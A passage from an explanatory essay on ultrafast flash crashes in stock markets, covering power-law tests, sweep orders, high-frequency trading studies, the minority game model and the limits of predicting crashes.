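where *x*₀ is the smallest size counted and *k* determines how quickly large events become rare. Suppose *x*₀ is 0.8 percent and *k* is 2, a value chosen only for illustration. Of 1,000 events, 250 would then exceed 1.6 percent, about 63 would exceed 3.2 percent and 10 would exceed 8 percent. If the numbers instead fell by a factor of four with every additional 0.8 percentage points, there would again be 250 events above 1.6 percent, but only about 16 above 3.2 percent and almost certainly none above 8 percent. A power law leaves much more room for very large events.

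Statisticians usually test whether a power law fits by finding the one closest to the data and measuring the largest gap between the two. They then draw many artificial samples of the same size from that power law and measure each one's gap in the same way. The *p* value is the share of artificial samples that fit worse than the real data. A value near 1 means that the data are as close to a power law as could be expected, while a value near 0 means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap.

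Johnson and colleagues repeated their test with different minimum event durations. When they included only events longer than one second, the power law fit well, with *p* close to 1. As they included shorter events, it stopped fitting. They place the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes.

Some of this change could come from sample size. Few of the events lasted longer than a second, so lowering the limit gave the test many more data as well as shorter events. A small sample rarely fails a test of this kind, because random variation hides all but the largest misfits. The researchers say that other statistical measures show the same transition. A good additional check would be to draw random samples of short events, each no larger than the sample of long ones, and see whether a power law fits those too.

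### A chess grandmaster's reaction time

In *Brave new world*, a review for the British government's Foresight project, Johnson and Zhao explain why a failed power law matters. Price charts look much alike whether each point stands for a month, a week or a day. If this resemblance continued below one second, ultrafast trading would just be ordinary trading sped up. They argue that the resemblance stops at roughly 600 to 800 milliseconds, near the limit of human reaction, where the market changes from a mixture of people and programs to programs alone.

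They also suggest why programs by themselves would cause more jumps. A program that has to decide within milliseconds must be short, which limits the strategies it can use. The people who write these programs have similar training, read the same trade magazines and go to the same conferences. Many firms may therefore have the same strategy without knowing it and use it at the same moment. This is called crowding. A simple model of competing agents produces large, sudden price changes under these conditions. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots*, a 2013 University of Miami press release, Johnson calls such a group of programs a "cyber mob".

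The evidence for the human part of this theory is that two numbers match. The change for crashes comes at about 650 milliseconds, which is also how long a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues find this remarkable, but the grandmaster's time covers only noticing. Traders influence a price by acting, and the researchers themselves put noticing and acting together at about one second. They explain the later threshold for spikes by saying that most investors own shares and so have more reason to hurry when prices fall. That is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the data. Published reaction times range from 600 milliseconds to a full second, so almost any threshold in between would have matched one of them.

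A price record also doesn't show who traded. Johnson and colleagues accept that deciding between explanations may require data on the traders' identities. People can't respond to a crash that is over in 100 milliseconds, but a person might still start one by sending a large order, however long they took to decide on it.

### How a single order can make ten ticks

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offer an explanation that doesn't require many programs acting together. They used Nanex's selection rule and examined the 5,140 events from September to November 2008 and May 2010, more than a quarter of the whole period's total.

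American shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own order book. Under the SEC's Regulation NMS, an exchange may not fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but the rules protect only the best quote on each exchange. An exchange can fill an intermarket sweep order at once without checking the others. The sender must also send the other exchanges orders large enough to take their best quotes.

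In a hypothetical example, exchange A has eleven bids for 100 shares each, at five-cent intervals from $50.00 down to $49.50. Exchange B has a bid for 300 shares at $50.00 and another for 5,000 at $49.99. A trader sends a sweep order for 1,100 shares to A, with a lowest price of $49.50, and an order for 300 shares to B. The order to B takes the protected bid, which satisfies the rules. The order to A fills all eleven bids, so the price there ticks down ten times and falls by 1 percent, while B's 5,000-share bid at $49.99 remains unfilled. If the order to A takes less than 1.5 seconds, it meets every condition for an ultrafast extreme event on its own.

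Golub and colleagues traced 67.85 percent of the events to sweep orders. In another 4.64 percent, an exchange had received an ordinary order, forwarded enough of it to take the best quotes elsewhere, and filled the rest from its own thin book. They could not classify the remaining 27.51 percent. A typical event occurred on 7 October 2008, when Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89, or 1.6 percent, in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades in the fall, the last 57 were labeled as sweep orders.

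Johnson and colleagues had argued against regulation as the cause. They reasoned that a faulty rule for falling markets could not be responsible, because spikes were about as common as crashes. This argument does not count against Golub and colleagues' explanation, because the rules on protected quotes apply to both buying and selling. However, the four months Golub and colleagues studied all came after those rules took effect in 2007, so their sample can't show whether the rules made such events more common.

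The label on a trade identifies the type of order but not the sender, so 57 sweep trades in a row could come from one trader or several. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds and contained 19 trades, but an exchange's computer should be able to match one order with a series of waiting bids much faster than that. Either the exchanges reported trades late, or many events consisted of several orders with time in between for other programs to react. In 38 percent of the events, traders had also cancelled the best displayed quote before the public data feed could report that it was gone. Golub and colleagues suspect that high-frequency traders caused most events, since ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders themselves, but they call this speculation. Brokers can use such orders for slower clients.

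An independent study also found many events with one dominant price jump. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, applied nearly the same rule to the companies in the S&P 500 and found 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008. The largest single jump in the best bid (for crashes) or the best ask (for spikes) was at least 0.5 percent in 57 percent of the crashes and 60 percent of the spikes. In 40 percent of the crashes and 45 percent of the spikes, that jump alone passed the 0.8 percent limit. The researchers conclude that large market orders, which both people and programs can send, are the main cause, and that their results do not support Johnson's theory.

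These shares are probably too high, because Braun and colleagues assume that only a large order can make the best bid drop abruptly. It also drops when market makers cancel their bids, and in that case programs may well be reacting to one another. Their time stamps were accurate only to the second, and they spaced the trades evenly within each second, so they could not use timing to tell a burst of small orders from a single large one.

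Even so, the two studies make it hard to treat all 18,520 events as emergent collective states. If a trader orders a sale down to $49.50 and the price goes to $49.50, the order is enough to explain the fall. The count must include many such events, along with an unknown number in which programs reacted to one another.

### The banks in 2008

The ten shares with the most events were all in financial institutions, and the events became more frequent during the financial crisis. Johnson and colleagues compare them to tiny cracks that form in an aircraft's fuselage before a piece breaks off, and suggest a hidden relationship between the fast events and the slow collapse of the financial system.

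The correlation is strong. Golub and colleagues list 1,058 events in September 2008, 2,919 in October and 672 in November, a quarter of the five-year total. But the peak came after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and it is easier to see how the crisis could have caused the events than the reverse. The limit of 0.8 percent stayed the same throughout, so when share prices swing by several percent a day, many more moves will exceed it even if the programs have not changed.

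Thin order books could explain why banks topped the list. Braun and colleagues found an average of 33 events per financial company, compared with about three per maker of food and other household staples. They also found many empty price levels in the order book of Goldman Sachs, which had 124 events in 2008, but hardly any in that of Apple, which had nine.

Some events may also have had an outside cause that affected several companies at once. At 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, eight crashes occurred within one second, all in shares of energy companies. That was a Wednesday, and the American government publishes weekly figures on oil inventories at about that time on Wednesdays. If the figures set off the selling, these crashes were a very fast reaction to news and not endogenous, although similarities between the trading programs could still have made them worse.

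### What fast traders did

To learn who pushes prices in such moments, researchers need records that identify the traders. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, used records close to this for Nasdaq trades in 2008 and 2009. The records show whether one of 26 high-frequency trading firms was on either side of each trade, and which side demanded immediate execution. The researchers divided the trading in 40 large companies' shares into ten-second intervals, subtracted the part of each price change that reflected the whole market, and took the most extreme 0.1 percent, or 45,200 price moves. Sokolov (2017), a co-author, includes the full study in his thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*.

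In an average move, the fast traders bought or sold 2,296 shares in the direction of the price with orders for immediate execution. Their standing orders absorbed 2,539 shares from others trading in that direction, so overall they traded 243 shares against the move and slowed it slightly. When only one company's share price made an extreme move, they traded a net 1,296 shares against it. When several did so in the same ten seconds, they traded a net 549 shares in the direction of each move.

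Sokolov and his co-authors attribute the difference to risk. A firm that buys one falling share can wait for it to recover, but if it buys ten, its possible losses add up. Its programs then reach their risk limits and trade less, cutting standing offers more than orders for immediate execution. Each firm's limit is a sensible precaution, but when many firms reach theirs at the same time, buyers disappear from many shares at once, which none of the firms intended. The difference is better evidence for interaction than the count of 18,520, because it shows how one group's behaviour depends on events elsewhere in the market. The link to risk limits is an inference, however, because the researchers could not see individual firms' positions.

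Their results leave open what happens within a second. The average move in their sample was 0.478 percent over ten seconds, smaller and slower than the events Johnson and colleagues counted. Looking second by second, they found no sign that fast traders switched from slowing a price move to driving it, but they concede that fast traders may drive it for the first few milliseconds. Their data also covered only trades on Nasdaq, which handled 30 to 40 percent of the trading in these shares.

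Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) shortened the window to 1.5 seconds, using 74 companies listed on Nasdaq from 2008 to 2010. They call fast traders' behaviour around such crashes ambiguous overall, but found that in extreme moves fast traders made the crash significantly worse while slower traders supported the price. They say this contradicts Brogaard and colleagues. Both results could be correct if fast traders sell during the first second of a fall and buy over the next nine, because a ten-second total shows only their net trading. Since the second-by-second figures show no sign of this switch, it would have to be limited to a small minority of the 45,200 moves, perhaps the fastest.

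### Predicting an event and causing one

These events are more likely in volatile months and in shares with thin order books, and somebody who could see the books would have known that Goldman Sachs was more at risk than Apple. Predicting when one will happen is much harder. *Are high frequency traders responsible for extreme price movements?*, an article in Economic Analysis and Policy, examines a measure called VPIN, which uses the balance of buying and selling to estimate how likely it is that well-informed traders are active. VPIN rises rapidly before a price jump but peaks only after it, so the peak comes too late to be a warning. The rise could serve as one if it seldom happened at other times.

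Causing an event is easier than predicting one because, as in the example with two exchanges, the seller chooses the moment, the direction and the lowest price. Selling the 1,100 shares on exchange A brings in $54,725. Selling 100 of them there at $50.00 and the other 1,000 to the large bid on exchange B would have brought in $54,990. The 1 percent fall therefore costs the seller $265. The trades appear publicly with a sweep-order label but without the seller's name.

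This gives someone control over one exchange's price for a moment, and it works because nobody else has to react. To profit, a manipulator would usually need other traders to follow, and their reactions vary widely. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of events had almost fully reversed after one trade, while about 30 percent had recovered by less than a fifth even after dozens of trades. None of these studies shows that anyone caused an event on purpose.

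## A model that can be solved: the minority game

Records of real markets show prices and sometimes which accounts made the trades, but not the rules that the programs followed. To explain their 18,520 ultrafast events, Johnson and colleagues therefore used a model, which grew out of a puzzle about a bar, whose rules they could all write themselves.

### The bar problem

El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, used to have Irish music on Thursday nights. In the version of the story that Complexity Explorer tells in an online course, a hundred people want to go, but the room comfortably holds only about sixty. Each would rather stay home if more than sixty turn up. They decide independently, knowing only the attendance in past weeks.

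Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, used the bar to argue that economists expect more logical deduction from people than people can deliver. No forecasting method can work if everyone uses it. If all hundred people use a method that predicts forty visitors, they all go, and if it predicts eighty, nobody goes, so the forecast is wrong either way. People therefore have to use different rules of thumb and drop the ones that keep failing. Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022) quotes an example from Arthur in which 70 percent of the forecasts are above sixty for a while. Only thirty people then come on an average night, so people start to trust forecasts near thirty more than the high ones, and attendance recovers. Arthur's 1994 working paper, *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem*, adds that individual beliefs never settle down, although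 the mixture of beliefs does.

In 1997 the physicists Challet and Zhang replaced the bar with two equivalent sides in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In their minority game, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose a side, and those on the less crowded side win. If the sides are buying and selling, the game becomes a crude market, because someone who sells while most others are buying can expect a better price.

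### The rules

Traders don't have to trade all the time, so later versions of the game let agents sit out. *Managing catastrophic changes in a collective* (Lamper, Jefferies and colleagues, 2002) describes one such version, which works as follows when the two sides are buying and selling.

1. At the start, each of *N* agents draws *s* strategies at random and keeps them for the whole run. A strategy is a table that says "buy" or "sell" for every possible sequence of the last *m* price moves. With *m* = 3 there are eight sequences, from fall-fall-fall to rise-rise-rise, so each strategy has eight entries.
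2. In every round, all agents see the same last *m* moves and nothing else.
3. Each agent follows whichever of its strategies has the highest score over the last *T* rounds. If none of them reaches a minimum score, the agent sits out. If two strategies tie for the highest score and disagree, the agent tosses a coin.
4. The price changes by the number of buyers minus the number of sellers.
5. The smaller side wins, and a coin toss picks the winner if the sides are equal. Every strategy that recommended the winning side gains a point and every other strategy loses one, whether or not anybody used it.
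6. The newest price move joins the record and the oldest of the *m* moves drops out.

The minimum score is *T*(2τ − 1), where τ is the share of correct forecasts an agent requires before it trades. Lamper and colleagues ran the model with 101 agents, two strategies each, *m* = 3, *T* = 60 and τ = 0.53, which gives a minimum of 3.6 points. After 60 rounds a score is always even, so a strategy needs at least four points, or 32 correct forecasts out of 60.

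No news enters this market, and there is no company whose value could change. If the price crashes, the agents' coin tosses and their reactions to earlier prices must have caused it.

### Four rounds by hand

The smallest useful example has three agents, each with two strategies and a memory of one move. For simplicity, every agent trades in every round. Only four strategies are possible: always buy, always sell, follow the last move (buy after a rise, sell after a fall) and oppose it (sell after a rise, buy after a fall). Suppose agent A has drawn "always buy" and "oppose", B has "always buy" and "follow", and C has "always sell" and "follow". All scores start at zero, and the price has just fallen to 100.

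| Round | Last move | A | B | C | New price | Winning side | Strategies that gain a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fall | Buys | Sells (coin) | Sells | 99 | Buying | Always buy, oppose |
| 2 | Fall | Buys | Buys | Sells | 100 | Selling | Always sell, follow |
| 3 | Rise | Buys (coin) | Buys | Buys (coin) | 103 | Selling | Always sell, oppose |
| 4 | Rise | Sells | Buys | Sells | 102 | Buying | Always buy, follow |

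In the first round, B's strategies disagree and have equal scores, so B tosses a coin and sells. Buying wins, so B now prefers "always buy" and buys in the second round, which puts the buyers in the majority and makes them lose. As in the bar problem, a winning choice attracts more players, and this makes it lose.

In round 3, two coins happen to come up the same way, all three agents buy, and the price jumps by three. None of the agents was aiming for this small crowd, since nobody wins when all three buy.

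After the fourth round, all scores have returned to zero and the last move is again a fall, so the game is back where it started. In rounds 1 and 3 the scores were level, so coin tosses affected the outcome. In rounds 2 and 4 some strategies were ahead, so nobody needed a coin, and anyone who knew the scores could have predicted the price.

### Counting crowds

How often agents end up on the same side depends on how many strategies they can choose from. A memory of three moves allows 256 strategies, and a memory of eight allows about 10⁷⁷, but most of these are near-copies whose tables differ in a few entries. For a memory of m moves, Challet and Zhang found a much smaller set of 2ᵐ⁺¹ strategies, any two of which give opposite instructions either always or exactly half of the time. According to Lamper and colleagues, this set reproduces the main features of the full game.

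Crowding therefore depends on the ratio of effectively different strategies to agents,

η = 2ᵐ⁺¹ / *N*

With 101 agents and *m* = 3, η is 16/101, or 0.16, so there are more than six agents per strategy. With *m* = 8, η is 512/101, or 5.1, and most strategies have no user.

The effect on prices follows from counting the agents that use the highest-scoring strategy and those that use its exact opposite. For *m* = 3 there are 16 strategies, and each agent draws two at random and uses the one with the better score. An agent therefore uses the top strategy if it drew it at least once, which has a probability of 1 − (15/16)², or 12.1 percent. That is about 12 of the 101 agents. The opposite strategy ranks last, so an agent uses it only if it drew it twice, which happens to one agent in 256. On average, about 12 agents act together and 0.4 do the reverse, a surplus of 11.8.

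The other seven pairs of opposites have surpluses of 10.3, 8.7, 7.1, 5.5, 3.9, 2.4 and 0.8. Strategies from different pairs agree half of the time, so their surpluses are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other, and they are combined by adding their squares. The standard deviation of the price change in one round, σ, is therefore the square root of 11.8² + 10.3² + … + 0.8², which is 20.6. It measures the size of a typical swing.

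Johnson and colleagues give formulas for the general case. Write *Q* for the number of effectively different strategies, 2ᵐ⁺¹. When η is below 1 and each agent has two strategies, σ lies between

*N* × √[(1 − 1/*Q*²) / 3*Q*]  and  *N* × √[2(1 − 1/*Q*²) / 3*Q*]

The count above reproduces the upper limit. The lower limit is smaller by a factor of √2, and σ moves towards it when chance has mixed the strategies more thoroughly among the agents. When η is above 1, the formula is approximately

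σ = √[*N*(1 − *N*/*Q*)]

For 101 agents the results are as follows.

| Memory *m* | Effectively different strategies | Agents per strategy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12.6 | 20.5 to 28.9 |
| 3 | 16 | 6.3 | 14.5 to 20.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 3.2 | 10.3 to 14.6 |
| 7 | 256 | 0.39 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 512 | 0.20 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 0.05 | 9.8 |

The table omits memories of five and six, where η is close to 1 and neither formula is reliable. If all 101 agents chose by tossing coins, σ would be √101, or about 10. With a memory of three, the agents' strategies make the market one and a half to two times as volatile as coin tossing would. With a memory of seven or eight, they make it slightly less volatile than coin tossing would.

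Doubling the number of agents to 202 doubles σ when *m* = 3, because every crowd doubles in size, but raises σ only from 9.0 to 11.1 when *m* = 8.

The boundary is close to η = 1 but not exactly there. *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?* reports that agents win more often than by chance when 2ᵐ⁺¹ is about equal to *N* times *s*, the total number of strategies they hold. 101 agents with two strategies each hold 202 in total, so the market is calmest between *m* = 6 and *m* = 7.

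### Why speed shortens memory

Johnson and colleagues argue that fast programs have to be simple and therefore crowd together. In the model, a program that has no time to consult a long record has a small *m*, so η falls below 1 and the price swings widely. People follow many different ideas and can override their programs, which raises the number of strategies in use. The researchers therefore take η below 1 to represent the market of programs alone and η above 1 to represent the slower market in which people also take part.

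This explanation is elegant, but the number of traders, the second half of the ratio, gets little attention. Faster trading also reduces the number of traders who can keep up. With a memory of three, the sixteen high-frequency accounts in the E-mini market of May 2010 would give a ratio of exactly 1, on the border between the two kinds of market. Whether speed leads to crowding depends on whether the number of usable strategies shrinks faster than the number of traders, and nobody has measured either for the 2006 to 2011 events in Johnson and colleagues' data.

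The formulas also assume that nearly everyone plays in every round. When many agents sit out, the ratio should count only those who trade, and that number keeps changing. This may explain why the largest single price changes in Lamper and colleagues' run roughly followed a power law, with an exponent of about 3.7. With 101 agents and a memory of three, the run should be deep in the crowded range, where Johnson and colleagues expect the sizes of crashes not to follow a power law. The two findings don't contradict each other, because a whole crash and a single price change are different quantities, but they show how loosely the model fits the failure of the power law in the real data.

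### How a crash builds up

A crash requires the price to move the same way many times in a row, not just swing widely in every round. This has to happen even though the rules reward agents for opposing the majority.

The eight possible records for *m* = 3 form a small network. Fall-fall-fall can be followed only by fall-fall-fall again or by fall-fall-rise, depending on whether the price falls or rises. Only fall-fall-fall and rise-rise-rise can be followed by themselves. During a long, uninterrupted fall, the record therefore stays at fall-fall-fall.

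Suppose this record has come up nine times in the last 60 rounds, and the price rose after it eight times and fell once. A rise means most agents bought, so selling won eight times and lost once. Every strategy that sells after fall-fall-fall has therefore gained a net seven points from those nine rounds, and every strategy that buys has lost seven. Lamper and colleagues call this lead the weight of the record. The strategies' results at other records average out across each group, so the typical "sell" strategy is seven points up overall and the typical "buy" strategy is seven points down.

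When fall-fall-fall comes up again, most agents with a strategy good enough to use will sell. The price falls, the record is still fall-fall-fall, and most of them sell again. But the sellers are now in the majority, so they lose. Each fall takes one point from the "sell" strategies and gives one to the "buy" strategies, so the lead is gone after seven falls. The weight is therefore an upper limit on the length of the crash, which can end sooner because agents stop using a strategy once its score drops below the minimum. If all the "sell" strategies had exactly seven points and the minimum was 3.6, the formula would give a length of 3.4 rounds. Old results also drop out of the 60-round window during the crash and can lengthen or shorten it a little.

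A lead of one or two points usually disappears the next time the record comes up, which is why most price moves are small. Larger leads need another cause, which Lamper and colleagues find in the random draw of strategies at the start of the game. The draw never distributes strategies perfectly evenly, so when the scores are nearly level, the leftover imbalance can repeatedly push the price in the same direction after a particular record.

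Crashes can also pass through several records. In one cycle of five moves, there are four falls and one rise before the game returns to the record fall-fall-fall. On a chart, this looks like a fall with brief pauses.

A flash crash also needs a recovery. In a run that Johnson and colleagues show, the pattern rise-rise-rise had a large weight, opposite in sign to the first. The price dropped until the first weight was used up, wandered until it had risen three times in a row, and then shot back up. Without the second weight, it would have stayed down. No exchange paused trading, and no bargain hunters arrived from outside.

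The same mechanism can make a crash recur. The crash erases the lead, leaving the two groups of strategies tied. Later, the rounds in which the lead built up drop out of the agents' 60-round memory while the crash is still in it, so the lead reverses. Further play corrects this reversal too. When the crash then drops out of memory, the original lead returns. Whether a second crash follows depends on whether the price happens to return to the same record.

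Lamper and colleagues also examined the coin tosses before large moves and found none that had directly triggered one. The crash grew out of many earlier rounds, which makes it a purer example of a collective crash than that of 6 May 2010, when a large sale at least determined the timing.

### Forecasting the crash

Large moves in the model are easy to predict, even though coin tosses make it random. This is because agents toss coins when their strategies tie, and a large lead breaks ties, as in the game with three agents.

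Suppose 50 agents play in a round. Thirty have a clear instruction to sell, eight to buy, and twelve will toss a coin. Even if all twelve coins come up for buying, there will be thirty sellers and twenty buyers, so the price is certain to fall, though the size of the fall is uncertain. In general, the coin tosses cannot change the direction of the price when the undecided agents are fewer than the difference between the numbers of decided sellers and decided buyers, and before a crash that difference is large.

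In *Predictability of large future changes in a competitive evolving population*, Lamper, Howison and Johnson (2002) tested how much of this an outsider could use. They ran a game with 101 agents and treated it as a black box. The forecaster sees only the price and doesn't know the memory length, the minimum score or which strategies each agent holds. The forecaster feeds the price series into many trial games with different settings and checks, round by round, whether the balance of "buy" and "sell" among each trial's successful strategies matches the actual price changes. The trial game with the best match had the same settings as the hidden one.

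The forecaster then calculates the probability of each sequence of rises and falls that could come next. For single rounds, its total squared error was about 40 percent of that from always predicting no change. In the main test, the researchers fitted the forecaster to the first 3,000 rounds of a 5,000-round series and examined the twenty largest moves in the rest. About half came in periods when the range of likely outcomes was narrow, and the forecast gave both their direction and their size. For the others it gave only the direction, with high probability.

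*An Investigation of Crash Avoidance in a Complex System*, by Hart, Lamper and Johnson, examines how early a warning of a crash can come. They computed all 949 courses the game could have taken in the 56 rounds around one simulated crash, which they call typical. For the first twelve rounds, only one course was possible. Around round 33 nearly all of the courses turned downward together, and around round 50 they scattered. At the start, 33 rounds ahead, a crash was highly likely but not certain.

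These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can predict such states, because in this model the moves that matter most are often easier to forecast than ordinary ones. But the forecaster has to run its own copy of the game, so the crash may still be emergent in Bedau's sense, meaning that it can be derived only by simulation. Such a state is still predictable if the simulation finishes before the state occurs.

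### Steering with a few agents

If a crash is likely but not certain, a small push at the right moment should prevent it. The kind of push that works depends on how much the person making it knows.

Someone who knows almost nothing about the other agents can add agents with random strategies. According to Johnson and colleagues, this can reduce the swings towards their lower limit, by a factor of up to √2, or 29 percent. The net benefit is smaller because the added agents also trade. Ten extra agents raise both limits by about 10 percent, so with *m* = 3 the swings can fall from 20.6 to 16.0 at best.

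Somebody who knows which strategies are popular can add agents that do the opposite. Johnson and colleagues expect this to shrink extreme events by an order of magnitude. Based on the earlier count, shrinking ordinary swings that much would probably take many agents. Twelve agents who always did the opposite of the top strategy would cancel the largest surplus and lower σ from 20.6 to 16.8. Cancelling all eight surpluses would take about 50 agents, half the original number. A tenfold reduction with few agents is plausible only if they target the crowd behind one particular crash.

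The most efficient method requires a table of how many agents hold each pair of strategies. In *Predictability, Risk and Online Management in a Complex System of Adaptive Agents*, Smith and Johnson use such a table to calculate the probability of each price some rounds ahead. In their example, the price was heading for 110, a level it was supposed to avoid, and a minor change in the mix of agents moved the whole range of likely prices away from it. Two populations with the same table have the same probabilities of future prices, so the person managing the system does not have to know which strategies any individual agent holds.

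*Evolution Management in a Complex Adaptive System*, a shorter companion paper by the same two researchers, explains which added agents can steer the market. The agents have to lean the same way, which in practice means that many of them hold two identical strategies and so cannot switch between strategies. A balanced group adds noise without pushing the price in either direction, so adding random agents can dampen the market but not steer it.

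Lamper and colleagues propose a method that needs no such table, because it estimates the weights from past price moves alone. The method is to watch the weight of fall-fall-fall and, if it grows large, keep the price from reaching that record until the weight has shrunk. For example, if the last moves are rise-fall-fall, one more fall would complete the record, and a few purchases could turn that fall into a rise. Hart and colleagues find that a single agent may be enough when the two sides are nearly equal.

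Hart and colleagues also found a less obvious remedy, which is to provoke a small drop early to prevent a large one later. They compare it to a vaccination. Of the 949 courses, those that ended better than average were just over twice as likely to follow three falls in a row with another fall before the crash as those that ended worse. Each of these early falls took a point from the "sell" strategies and released some of the tension.

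This analysis was meant for a regulator, but someone who wanted a crash could also use it. They could let the weight grow and then push the price into fall-fall-fall with a few trades that look like anybody else's. Covert control is therefore possible within the model, for the same reason that forecasting is. The control is coarse, because the manipulator can choose whether and roughly when the price falls, but the length of the fall depends on a weight that the other agents have built up.

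### The distance to a real market

The model has no order book. A surplus of ten sellers always lowers the price by ten units, so the model leaves out the effect of vanishing bids on 6 May 2010. Agents in the game can sit out, which resembles a market maker's withdrawal, but their absence does not make the price more sensitive to the remaining orders.

Every agent also trades one unit at the same moment as all the others and has the same length of memory. Nobody runs out of money or reaches a risk limit. The strategies never change, whereas owners of real trading algorithms keep rewriting theirs. The minority rule is also open to question, because a trader who buys early in a rise profits when others buy later, and so gains by joining the majority early. Smith and Johnson note that their method works with other rules for winning, including one that rewards the majority. But the account of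 why a crash ends depends on the minority rule, since the "sell" strategies lose points because most agents follow them.

The black-box test was limited because the hidden market was another minority game, so the forecaster had to find only the right settings, not the right kind of model. As support from real prices, Lamper, Howison and Johnson cite a paper by Mansilla that reports greater predictability before extreme moves in financial markets. Johnson and colleagues compare their model with real events only in outline. It produces more large moves when memories are short, as the market produces more events at short durations, and it can generate recoveries. They leave to future work the more important test of estimating the weight from past price moves and predicting, before a real crash happens, how long it will last.

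That test would be demanding. If each tick was one round, the model would require a lead of at least 20 points in the moves before the 20 downward ticks in Ambac's shares. The moves are on record, so a researcher could look for such a lead, but would first have to decide how many past moves the programs used, over how many rounds they kept score, and what counts as a round. With enough freedom in these choices, it is easy to find a lead after the event.

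The forecaster in these studies never trades, so even a successful test might not hold up in a real market. A real forecaster and its competitors would trade on the pattern, and it would disappear, as a quiet night at El Farol does once everyone expects it. This would not necessarily make the market safer. *Instability and Information* (Patzelt, 2014) presents a trading model in which agents remove every predictable price change by exploiting it. Their strategies end up in perfect balance, and the price becomes extremely sensitive to small disturbances. In Patzelt's group experiments with people, removing predictable short-term changes produced bubbles.

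## Why such states resist prediction

In the minority game, a forecaster can predict a crash by running a copy of the game ahead of the original. A real market has many more agents, which act at irregular times, change their behaviour as they learn, and trade on whatever a forecaster finds. Each of these differences makes prediction harder, but none rules out every kind of forecast.

### Billions of possible sequences

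Programs in a market don't take turns, so the same actions can reach an exchange in many sequences, and the sequence can determine the outcome. In the earlier example of the thin order book, a market maker's new bid for 10,000 shares at $50.00 keeps the price from moving if it arrives a millisecond before the sale. If it arrives a millisecond after, the price has already fallen by 3 percent and the second program is selling.

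Suppose *k* agents each carry out *n* actions in a fixed sequence, but the sequences can mix in any way. There are (*kn*)! ways to arrange all the actions, where the exclamation mark means multiplying all whole numbers from 1 up to that number. Only one in *n*! of these puts a given agent's actions in the right sequence, so the count has to be divided by *n*! once for each agent:

number of possible orders = (*kn*)! / (*n*!)ᵏ

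Three agents with four actions each can act in 12!/(4!)³, or 34,650, different orders. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) uses this case and the next one in the table to show how quickly the number grows. The last column assumes a computer that can check a million orders per second.

| Agents | Actions each | Possible orders | Time to check all |
|---|---|---|---|
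| 3 | 4 | 34,650 | 0.03 seconds |
| 4 | 5 | 11,732,745,024 | 3.3 hours |
| 5 | 6 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 43,000 years |
| 16 | 10 | about 5 × 10¹⁷⁹ | never |

The E-mini market of May 2010 had sixteen high-frequency accounts, and each took far more than ten actions. The formula also leaves out choices, such as whether a program buys or sells at some point, which can double the number of cases. New agents can join at any time.

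Nobody can check every sequence in which the programs in a real market might act, but a random sample can be used to estimate the share of sequences that lead to a crash. If the true share is 5 percent, a sample of 10,000 will typically come within about 0.2 percentage points of it, whether there are a billion possible sequences or 10¹⁷⁹. The sample has to reflect how likely each sequence is, since a program with a faster connection usually acts first.

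Sampling often misses rare cases. If one order in a million causes a crash, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1 percent chance of including one, and a 95 percent chance requires a sample of about three million. Inverso and colleagues call simulation only marginally effective because it covers so few of the possible orders. That is fair if the aim is to prove that a market can't crash, but too harsh if the aim is to estimate how often it will.

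The raw count also exaggerates the difficulty. Two trades in unrelated shares can usually swap places without changing the result, and some methods of analysis handle whole sets of such cases at once. Exchanges can also reduce the count by using frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval and process them together, so the order of arrival within a batch no longer matters. If the three agents in the first row each acted once in each of four batches, only one sequence would be left to check.

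### Small differences that grow

A chaotic system follows fixed rules but never settles down or repeats itself, and tiny differences in its starting position grow until they are as large as its normal swings. Agents that learn from one another can produce chaos even in a very simple game.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, study a version of the bar problem with a very large population. In the simplest case, everyone learns at the same speed. If a share *x* of the population goes to the bar one night, the share on the next night is

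*x*′ = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*)e^(*a*(*x* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the attendance at which going out and staying home are equally attractive, and *a* measures how strongly people react to the previous night's attendance. With *b* at 60 percent, attendance settles at 60 percent as long as *a* is below about 8.3. The table shows two runs with *a* = 25 that start 0.1 percentage points apart.

| Night | Attendance, first run | Attendance, second run |
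|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| 8 | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| 9 | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| 13 | 42.5% | 31.8% |
| 17 | 35.2% | 67.0% |
| 18 | 99.6% | 26.1% |
| 19 | 1.3% | 99.9% |

For about a week, either run would have been a good forecast of the other. But by night 19, the bar is nearly empty in one run and full in the other.

The time for which a forecast remains useful is called its horizon. If an error grows on average by a factor of e^λ per round, an initial error δ reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after about

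*T* = ln(Δ/δ) / λ

rounds. Over the first nine nights of the example, the gap grew by about 50 percent per night, so λ was about 0.41. At that rate an error of 0.1 points reaches 10 points after 11 nights. Measuring the starting attendance a hundred times more accurately extends the horizon to about 22 nights, and another hundredfold improvement extends it to 34. Better data always help, but each additional night costs more than the last.

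The average attendance is much easier to predict. Write *L* for ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The rule then becomes *L*′ = *L* − *a*(*x* − *b*), and adding this up over *n* nights gives

average attendance = *b* + (*L*₀ − *L*ₙ) / (*an*)

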